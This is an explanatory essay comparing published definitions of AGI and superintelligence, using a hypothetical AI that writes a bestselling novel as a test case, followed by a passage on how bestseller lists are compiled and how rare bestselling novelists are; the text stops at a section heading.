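# AGI, Superintelligence and the Bestselling Book Test

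## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and the question a bestselling book raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds people at virtually all of it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, describes AGI in its short overview *AGI* as a hypothetical system that would at least equal humans at the great majority of cognitive tasks, and warns that definitions vary. Many writers on superintelligence start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025), of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

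Both definitions use human ability as the standard, and a bestselling book (one that reaches a named sales list, such as that of the *New York Times*) poses a problem for that standard. Most adults could not write one even with a free year to try, so a system that writes one has outdone most people at something hard. But some people do write bestsellers, as every week's list shows. Is such a system superintelligent, or is it still within the human range?

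### Two opposed arguments

The case for superintelligence goes like this:

1. AGI is AI with human-level ability.
2. The typical human cannot write a bestselling book.
3. So a system that writes a bestselling book is above human level.
4. A system above human level is superintelligent.
5. So a system that writes a bestselling book is superintelligent.

The case against is shorter:

1. A performance is superhuman only if no human can match it.
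2. Some humans write bestselling books.
3. So writing a bestselling book is not a superhuman performance.
4. So a system that writes one is within the human range, and is not superintelligent.

Both arguments use sales as a sign of writing ability, but which books sell also depends a good deal on luck. Even if the book sold because it was good, the case for superintelligence still fails, and the case against it doesn't fully support its conclusion.

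### Which humans?

The argument for superintelligence works only if "human" changes meaning partway through. In the premise that the typical human cannot write a bestseller, "human" means an ordinary adult. In the claim that anything above human level is superintelligent, it has to mean the best humans. Otherwise the claim is absurd, because anyone better than an ordinary adult at something difficult would be superintelligent, including Agatha Christie and a competent tax lawyer. But if "human" means the best humans throughout, the premise about writing is false, because the best human writers of popular books do write bestsellers.

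People who write about AGI measure systems against different groups of humans, called comparison classes. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines "human-level AI" as a system that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average person can solve. METR's overview gives the common meaning of AGI but uses a stricter one for its own discussion: AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert's level, including long projects. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI policy, starts from the objection that there is no human level, because people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so even if someone fixed a human level for each skill, an AI system would probably be far above it in some and well below it in others. The chapter still uses the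 term, and defines "full" AGI as performing at or above the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task.

Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* reports that Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, considers the human level arbitrary, useful to economists and sociologists but much less interesting to a mathematician. That seems right in theory, but it does not help with the bestseller, because the case is puzzling only when we compare the system with people. A system that has written one bestseller is far ahead of the average adult but has not yet matched the novelists who reach the list year after year.

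AGI commonly means a system that does as well as humans *or better*, so a system far above human level still qualifies. Another mistake in the argument for superintelligence, and one that is easier to miss, is to assume that a system above human level must be something other than AGI. A system that wrote better than nine people in ten, or than all but a few thousand people alive, could still be called AGI if it had similar ability across other work.

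The argument against superintelligence has a sounder basis, since anything that some people do is not beyond people. The book alone therefore gives no reason to think that the system can do anything beyond every human. But it also doesn't show that the system can't, because doing something within the human range puts no upper limit on ability. A superintelligence could presumably write a bestseller, just as it could add seven and five, and nobody would conclude from the addition that it was no cleverer than a schoolchild.

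"Some humans" also covers many different people. The person who writes a thriller is seldom the one who proves a theorem, and perhaps neither could run a hospital. Keep the Future Human makes the same point about its own demanding version of AGI, which no single human could match and only a large group of top experts could match together. A system might therefore have no human equal overall, even if it only matched the best human at each task and never did anything that no human can do.

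### One task and all tasks

Depth is how well a system does one task, and breadth is how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. A chess engine beats every grandmaster but cannot write a simple message. Both are narrow superhuman systems. They show that even after one has settled which humans to count, being above human level at one task does not make a system superintelligent, because superintelligence covers all tasks.

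Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, said that Bostrom has to mention many domains in defining superintelligence because machines have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Erler and Müller note that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence. Their examples are Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. They add that Deep Blue is the narrower of the two, so even game-playing programs differ in breadth. Goertzel makes the same distinction between breadth and level of ability in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, where he mentions that he once formally defined the *generality* of an intelligence separately from its *degree*.

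Writing a novel that people want to finish calls on more abilities than multiplication or chess does. It takes a plot that holds together over several hundred pages, an ear for how people talk, knowledge of whatever the characters do for a living and some sense of what readers enjoy. That is a fair reason to take it more seriously as a sign of general intelligence. But each of those abilities could be at the level of a competent professional, so such a novel would be better evidence of AGI than of superintelligence. People also have a poor record of guessing which tasks need general intelligence. The notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that worked through Bostrom's 2014 book, include his observation that board games turned out to be easy for AI, while some tasks that people find easy, such as identifying objects, turned out to be hard. The rarity of a skill among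 humans is therefore weak evidence of what else a machine with that skill can do.

AISafety.info expects this unevenness to last. It says AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at everything. The literature often calls such an uneven profile "jagged". When a person writes a novel, readers can assume the author can also follow a conversation, learn a new card game and notice when a bill is wrong, because those abilities go together in people. The same assumption about a machine needs to be checked.

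Depth has its own difficulties. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, grades a machine's performance within a single class of problems:

- optimal, when nothing could do better;
- strongly superhuman, when the machine beats all humans by a significant margin;
- weakly superhuman, when it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time;
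- par-human, when it does about as well as most humans;
- subhuman, when it does worse than most humans.

Successful professionals, such as bestselling authors, fall between two grades on that scale because they are far above most people and level with a few. A bestselling author is above "par-human", since most humans could not have written the book. But "weakly superhuman" would require a system to beat the best writers on most occasions, and one book cannot show that. Superintelligence in Arbital's sense is further off still, since it requires a system to be strongly superhuman, or else optimal, in every cognitive domain.

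A system can be superhuman at a task and still get parts of it wrong. In November 2020 the chess engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players, from two pawns down. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* recounts that game and also gives a position that another engine, Stockfish, misjudges. White has extra pieces but they can accomplish nothing, and a human can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, which relies on deep search, scores the position as winning for White until someone plays the moves out. Since superhuman play at chess does not guarantee good judgement of every chess position, one successful thriller is weak evidence of how well the same system writes ghost stories, and weaker still of how well it gives tax advice.

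### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word AGI. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which means outdoing the cleverest person at everything the mind does. Good included every intellectual activity because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", which a machine that surpassed only novelists would not start.

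Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept both parts. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills and wisdom among them as well as creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but Bostrom denied that either is a superintelligence. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. One cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Similarly, a large publishing house brings out more bestsellers in a year than any one author could write, and nobody thinks the house is superintelligent. So even a feat beyond every individual would not be enough to establish superintelligence.

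In 2014 Bostrom wrote of exceeding "humans", a looser standard than "the best human brains", his wording in 1998. A reader who took "humans" to mean ordinary people might argue that writing a bestseller makes a system superintelligent, but the definition still requires it to exceed humans in virtually all domains. Bostrom probably did not intend the weaker reading, since he also described superintelligences, in a passage Wilks quotes, as outperforming "the best current human minds".

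AGI has a less tidy history. The earliest known use of the term is by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the danger of an arms race. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence. He cared about whether these systems could replace people in work ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle. He did not require consciousness or any skill beyond what the job called for, and he did not specify whose brain the systems had to rival.

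Gubrud also argued that a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably still surpass human capability, because it would not tire or take breaks, it would have direct access to calculating hardware, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. Applied to books, this argument also blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence. A system that wrote no better than a middling bestselling author, but finished a thousand novels in the time the author took to write one, would produce more than any human without writing better than any good author.

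Gubrud's usage went largely unnoticed. Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, under the provisional title "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said he thought this too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. He had considered "strong AI" but disliked it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to Deep Blue. He has doubts about "general" too, because he thinks no real intelligence will ever be totally general. The name described the breadth of a system's abilities but left open how good the system had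 to be, and compared with whom.

Some writers have since used the two terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, refers to "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and defines it in words very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Under that usage, a machine that could do every office job about as well as the people who now do them would not count as AGI, and there would be no term for it.

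## Where published definitions place a system that writes bestsellers

The definitions are easier to compare using two imagined systems. System A writes novels at the 99th percentile of published novelists but is far below an average adult at everything else. It cannot plan a train journey or learn a card game. System B writes exactly as well as A and matches the median adult at all other mental work. Their novels are equally good, so any definition that classifies the systems differently does so because of the breadth of their abilities.

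Both descriptions are about skill. A novelist of that rank may not make a bestseller list, depending on the list and the market, but we will assume for now that both systems do.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems on both performance (depth) and generality (breadth), using a grid with six rows and two columns. The narrow column covers systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers those that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems date from September 2023.

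| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models at short essays | None |
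| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, the paper's own example, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English.

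To place System A, one first has to name its task. If the task is writing English, A is compared with fluent adults, few of whom have finished writing a novel, and it is far above their 99th percentile. If the task is writing novels, A is compared with people who can write novels, and it is at the 99th percentile of those who have published one. Either way, A is an Exceptional Narrow AI, in the same cell as Deep Blue. It is not Superhuman, because one published novelist in a hundred still writes better.

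The choice of task would change the level of a weaker writer. A system that wrote as well as the median published novelist would be Competent at writing novels but probably Exceptional at writing English, even though both ratings would be for the same book. Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with everybody. Comparing it with working illustrators might have led to a different rating.

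System B belongs in the general column, where a system's level depends on the minimum it achieves over most tasks. Its novels therefore don't affect its rating, and a version of B that wrote like an ordinary adult would get the same one. B matches the median adult, but Competent AGI requires the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults, and at many tasks the median adult has almost no skill. Someone who has never written software, for example, is far below the median programmer. B would be a Competent AGI on a benchmark made of conversation, reading and everyday arithmetic, but it might only be Emerging, the level that ChatGPT had in 2023, on one with a lot of professional work.

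Morris and colleagues don't specify what that benchmark would contain or what share of the tasks a system would have to pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports another complaint. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as yes or no, and they propose five levels of breadth instead. This change would make little difference to A and B, which are extreme cases, but it would matter for a system that wrote novels, screenplays and speeches and could also teach a class.

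Two of the paper's principles apply to books. The first is that a system should count as AGI if it *can* do the required tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. An unpublished manuscript would then count as much as a bestseller, provided somebody could judge it, and sales would matter only as evidence of quality. The second is that benchmark tasks should be things that people value, including for artistic reasons, even if grading them takes human judgement. Novel-writing would be a reasonable item on such a benchmark, but only one of a great many.

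### Tests of money and short lists of tasks

Morris and colleagues also review nine earlier definitions of AGI and related concepts, some of which give odd results for a system that writes novels. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Neither imagined system qualifies, because novels are a small part of the economy and B only matches the median adult at other work.

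Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" for what he calls artificial capable intelligence. A system receives 100,000 dollars and has several months to turn it into a million. A very successful novel could earn that much, so System A might pass if the money came in quickly enough and a person dealt with the publisher. It would still be unable to plan a train journey. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. The paper rejects this definition because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The same objection applies to treating a book's royalties as a sign of general intelligence.

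The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks instead: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. According to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a system has to succeed at three or more of them. Writing a novel isn't on the list. System B would presumably perform like most adults, understanding the film and the novel but failing at the program and the proofs. Whether it counted as an AGI would then depend on whether it could cook, for which it would need a body. That seems a strange thing for the verdict to depend on, but any short list of tasks will have a similar problem. Another definition quoted in the same paper requires an AGI to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. B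 falls far short of that standard, and most other writers would call a system that met it superintelligent.

### Ten domains, and three points for writing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. They adapt it into ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

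| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Writing ability is worth three of the ten points for reading and writing, with one each for sentences, paragraphs and essays. A system earns all three by scoring 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, provided it has not memorised the answers. GPT-4 earned all three in 2023. Better writing earns no more points, so a system that writes like one of the best living novelists scores the same as one that writes a decent student essay.

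System A could score 17% in all, ten points less than GPT-4. That total includes all ten points for reading and writing, the single point for writing speed and, generously, all six for fluency, which covers things like thinking of different ways to express an idea.

GPT-4's scores give weak support to the idea that System A is possible, even though a good novel appears to need planning and some understanding of other minds. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the ten abilities depend on one another, yet GPT-4 earned full marks for writing and none for on-the-spot reasoning, the domain that includes both planning and theory of mind (working out what other people know and want). The support is weak because a novel demands far more planning and theory of mind than a short essay does. The scores do show that the link between writing well and reasoning well, which is fairly dependable in people,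 is looser in machines.

System B does better but still isn't an AGI by this definition, because it matches a median adult rather than a well-educated one. The points for science, social science and history depend on top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take after college-level courses at school. According to the paper, a top mark often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. Two more points are for calculus. A median adult would miss most of these points, and so would B. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension tested, and that a college degree would not be enough.

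Critics have concentrated on how the paper adds up the points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, when 90% on processing speed would still earn it nine points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average of the ten domains and proposes a measure based on coherence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the underlying theory is fixed and outside the control of anyone making a claim about AGI, but finds that someone still has to choose the weights, the adapted tests and the rule for combining them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system scoring 90% overall and zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile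 alongside the total.

These criticisms affect how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it has reached AGI, because a weighted average reaches 100% only if every domain does. If writing were given half of all the points, System A would score much closer to 100% but still fail.

GPT-5's 57% is also a year old, and stronger models may score much higher. But the figures are still in use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses Hendrycks and colleagues' table for its numerical profile of a frontier model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the "Levels of AGI" paper, also lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, which brings the company's approach somewhat closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

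### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. IQ would not do, because it ranks a person against a group, and machines can differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. Their informal starting point is that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is this:

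$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, meaning whatever system one wants to score.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V, with its two labels, is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
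- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in every possible environment, each multiplied by a weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

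A specialist scores very low under this rule. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which does very well in the chess environment. But chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores little in other environments. They show that a crude learning program would score higher. This program keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, takes the best one nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, so its total is higher even though it would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue.

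System A is a more extreme case. An environment that rewards an agent for pleasing human readers would need a description of those readers, which must be far longer than the rules of chess. Even if that description were only 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence, the environment's weight would be roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and the best novel ever written could add no more than that to the score. System A would score lower than the crude learning program, and System B would score about the same as a median adult.

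Nobody knows what that adult would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but are unsure about complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

The score is a single real number that doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. Apart from agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. Scores rise through better and better learners to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would choose the best possible action given everything it had observed. No computer could run AIXI exactly. The formula doesn't mark a boundary for AGI or ASI anywhere on this scale. To draw a line for AGI, someone would have to choose a human being, measure that person and put the line at their score. For ASI, they would have to decide how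 much higher is high enough. The measurement would also be approximate, because nobody can compute K exactly. The ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length.

### Where superintelligence begins

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including writing. His examples of what it could do include proving unsolved theorems, writing "extremely good novels" and producing difficult software from scratch. Of all these definitions, his comes closest to using a book as a test. But proving an unsolved theorem would go beyond what any human has done, whereas people write extremely good novels every year. Both imagined systems meet the novel-writing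 part of his description, assuming that the 99th percentile counts as extremely good, but neither meets the rest. Amodei also specifies the quality of the novels, not their sales, and an extremely good novel can sell poorly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superintelligence, which they define as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of mental problem where there is room to do better. They compare it with individual people, so a system could qualify without matching a university or a large company.

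*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar. The group, at Google DeepMind, includes both Legg and Hutter. The paper defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already outdo people in many respects, the group expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many things. System B writes brilliant novels but is otherwise ordinary, which is the kind of unevenness they expect, so they would call it an AGI.

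Genewein and colleagues equate this level with Competent AGI in the grid of Morris and colleagues, but the two differ slightly. The older definition, from Morris and colleagues, uses the median of people who have the relevant skill, while the newer one uses the median of all people. System B clearly meets the newer definition but may not meet the older one.

They define ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They set the bar this high partly to avoid arguing over whether millions of copies of a program are one system or many. For example, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group of that size is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also need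 less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less.

The date is there because people with better tools can do more, and without it the standard would rise with every useful invention. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, in which case nothing would ever count as superhuman. Their group of experts has a large staff and plenty of time, but it could not build an ASI starting from the technology of 2010. For books, the date also means that the rivals are novelists with word processors and search engines, not novelists who draft with the language models of 2026.

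The definition measures a collective by the best it could achieve, whether through an optimally sized team or through its best single member, so the comparison doesn't depend on ten thousand people writing a better novel together than one person would alone. With ten years available, the group could write tens of thousands of novels and submit the best of them. If it consisted of 10,000 typical published novelists, about a hundred of them would write better than System A or System B even working alone. Both systems would therefore lose at writing novels, the one thing they are good at, and System B would also lose at everything else.

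Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. A system would be superintelligent as a novelist, for example, if no editor could improve its manuscripts. They decide against this definition because it may set the bar much higher still, and because it can lead people to conclude that humans would have no role left. Someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

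One of their remarks partly supports calling a bestseller-writing system superintelligent. They say that a system performing at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it in none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. *Keep the Future Human* describes a very similar system, which no single person could match, but calls it "full" AGI. The remark doesn't support calling System B superintelligent, because B is an expert at only one thing. If B also reached expert level in law, chemistry, accountancy and most other fields, it would move into the intermediate class, but because of those fields and not because its novels had improved.

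### Whether "human level" means anything

Most of these definitions depend on a comparison with people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such a comparison cannot serve as a definition. People differ by talent, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment the human should get. Even a representative human, he argues, would not be generally intelligent in any formal sense, because human abilities suit the surroundings people grow up in, and people fail at long calculations that are trivial for a machine. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot support a theory.

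Majumdar would replace it with a claim that specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average score over tasks drawn at those frequencies. He holds that without these conditions, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, which is worse than being false.

An invented example shows how much the frequencies matter. System A scores 0.99 on writing tasks and 0.10 on everything else, while System B scores 0.99 and 0.50. If writing makes up 3% of the tasks, which is its weight in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, A averages 0.13 and B averages 0.51. If writing makes up 90% of the tasks, as it might for a fiction publisher, the averages are 0.90 and 0.94, and A looks almost as general as B. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the score that a system reaches on all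 but a small share of tasks. If that share is 5%, System A scores only 0.10 even for the publisher, because it does badly on 10% of the tasks.

Genewein and colleagues answer the worry about fixed points, though not in reply to Majumdar. Intelligence is a continuum on the Legg-Hutter score, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins, as long as the two are far apart. People can likewise disagree about how high a hill must be to count as a mountain and still agree that Everest is one.

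The reply works better for ASI than for AGI. No reasonable choice of people or tasks would make System A or System B superintelligent. Even if novel-writing were the only task that counted, some novelists would do it better than either system, at least if the scoring rewards quality rather than speed. But whether System B is an AGI depends on which people it is measured against, and Majumdar says nobody has fixed that. It is an AGI when compared with the median adult, but probably not when compared with a well-educated adult or a skilled practitioner. A continuum cannot settle which comparison to use. Genewein and colleagues also say they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They allow that it might be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, and someone would then have to decide how much novels should count.

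Despite Majumdar's objection, each definition can classify a system once it specifies the people and tasks used for comparison, and most specify at least the people. The table shows the results, including those for two definitions discussed earlier, from AISafety.info and *Keep the Future Human*. System B counts as AGI where the standard is an average or median person, and neither system counts as superintelligent under any definition in the table.

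| Definition | Standard | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info, human-level AI | An average person, on most cognitive problems | No | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median human, on most cognitive tasks | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | No; Exceptional Narrow AI | Depends on the tasks; otherwise Emerging AGI |
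| Marcus, five tasks | Success at three or more | No | Only if it can cook |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | A highly proficient, well-educated adult, in all ten domains | No; 17% at most | No; below 100% |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, full AGI | Top experts, on essentially every cognitive task | No | No |
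| Amodei, powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | No, though its novels qualify | No, though its novels qualify |
| Legg and Hutter, universal intelligence | None; a continuous score | Very low | About the score of a median adult, which nobody knows |
| Majumdar, AGI relative to stated tasks | Whatever tasks, scoring and resources one specifies | Undefined until then | Undefined until then |
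| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Better than every human, on a wide range of tasks | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, superintelligence | Much better than any human, on almost every mental problem | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts, on virtually all tasks | No | No |

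## What a place on a bestseller list measures

System A and System B write well by definition, but a real system would have to prove that it does. A bestseller list shows only how many copies of a book people bought in a given week. Good writing helps sell books, but so do a famous name, a large publisher and luck.

### How a book reaches a list

The *New York Times* list, the best known in the United States, ranks books by copies sold. Bookshops upload each week's sales, counted from Sunday to Saturday, by noon on Tuesday and mention anything unusual, according to the newspaper's *Tips on Becoming a New York Times Best-Seller Lists Reporting Store*. Slate reported in 2004 that almost 4,000 bookshops took part, along with wholesalers that supplied 50,000 other retailers, such as supermarkets and gift shops. The newspaper weights the figures to represent every outlet in the country, but it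 keeps the names of the shops and the details of the method secret. In a 1983 lawsuit, it successfully argued that the list was an editorial product, not a mathematically objective count.

Authors have long tried to game the list. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, recounts how the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported their sales, sent readers of *Valley of the Dolls* (1966) to them and bought copies there herself. In 1995 it came out that business writers had hired a firm to buy their book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, in bulk. The Times began printing a dagger beside titles with bulk sales that year, but one of its editors told Horowitz-Ghazi that people still try to influence the rankings.

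A book needs to sell fewer copies than one might expect to make the list. In *Success in books*, Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied the 2,468 novels that appeared on the Times hardcover fiction list between August 2008 and March 2016, using sales figures from BookScan, a database of US print sales. For most of the year, the median novel on the list sold between 4,000 and 8,000 copies a week. That figure passed 10,000 in summer and reached about 15,000 in early January, when the list still reflected Christmas shopping.

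Recent figures for a different list are similar. Publishers Weekly (2025), a trade magazine, ranks 25 hardcover novels a week. Last place took sales of 3,268 copies in the week ending September 20, 4,503 six weeks later, and 6,618 in the holiday season. First place can take several times as many. Lauren Palphreyman's *The Night Prince* sold 22,518 copies in the February week when it led the list (Publishers Weekly, 2026).

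Buying 5,000 copies at $30 each would cost $150,000. A company that wanted to advertise its AI system could easily afford that, though it would have to hide the purchases from the Times.

A high rank on Amazon can mean much less. Amazon ranks books in many categories as well as overall, and the top book in a narrow category has only outsold the few others in it. If those sell a copy or two a day, a dozen friends buying copies could put a book at the top. Even the overall ranking can change quickly. In July 2013 the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* reached first place in less than a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *J.K. Rowling's Pseudonymous Book Hits Number One on Amazon*. Publishers Weekly's *Slow Build for Cuckoo's Print Sales* reports that the novel was 95th on BookScan's chart of print sales for that week, partly because shops had run out of copies while Amazon was still taking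 orders.

### How rare bestselling novelists are

Yucesoy and colleagues counted 2,468 novels on the hardcover list, or about 314 a year. They put the number of new titles of all kinds in the United States at more than 100,000 a year. About 3% of new novels reached the list if a tenth of those titles were novels, and about 0.6% did if half were. The share would probably be much lower if every self-published novel were included.

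Only 854 authors wrote those 2,468 novels. How exceptional they are depends on the group they are compared with. The table gives the lowest percentile a bestselling novelist could occupy in each group if sales matched ability exactly.

| Comparison class | Assumed size | Share who reached the list | Lowest percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American adults | 250 million | 1 in 290,000 | 99.9997th |
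| People who have finished writing a novel | 1 million | 1 in 1,200 | 99.9th |
| Published novelists | 40,000 to 200,000 | 1 in 47 to 1 in 230 | 98th to 99.6th |

The second group's size is a guess. The third follows from the range of 10,000 to 50,000 new novels a year, assuming the average novelist published two during the period. Some of the 854 were not American, so the first row is also approximate.

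Even so, a bestselling author looks like one person in hundreds of thousands mainly because hardly anybody writes a novel. Among professional novelists, reaching the list is more like coming first in a large school year. The grid of Morris and colleagues separates Expert from Exceptional at the 99th percentile, so the weakest bestselling novelist would fall close to that line. A machine that has written one bestseller is in much the same position, except that it may have made many more attempts.

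Most of the 854 authors were already established. Only 145 had started publishing in 2008 or later, and 120 of those reached the list with their first book. Yucesoy and colleagues also found that an author's previous book predicts the sales of the next one well, unless the author changes genre. James Patterson published 94 hardcovers in the period, often with co-authors, and 51 of them became bestsellers. These authors keep selling either because they keep writing books people enjoy or because people buy names they know.

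### One novel under two names

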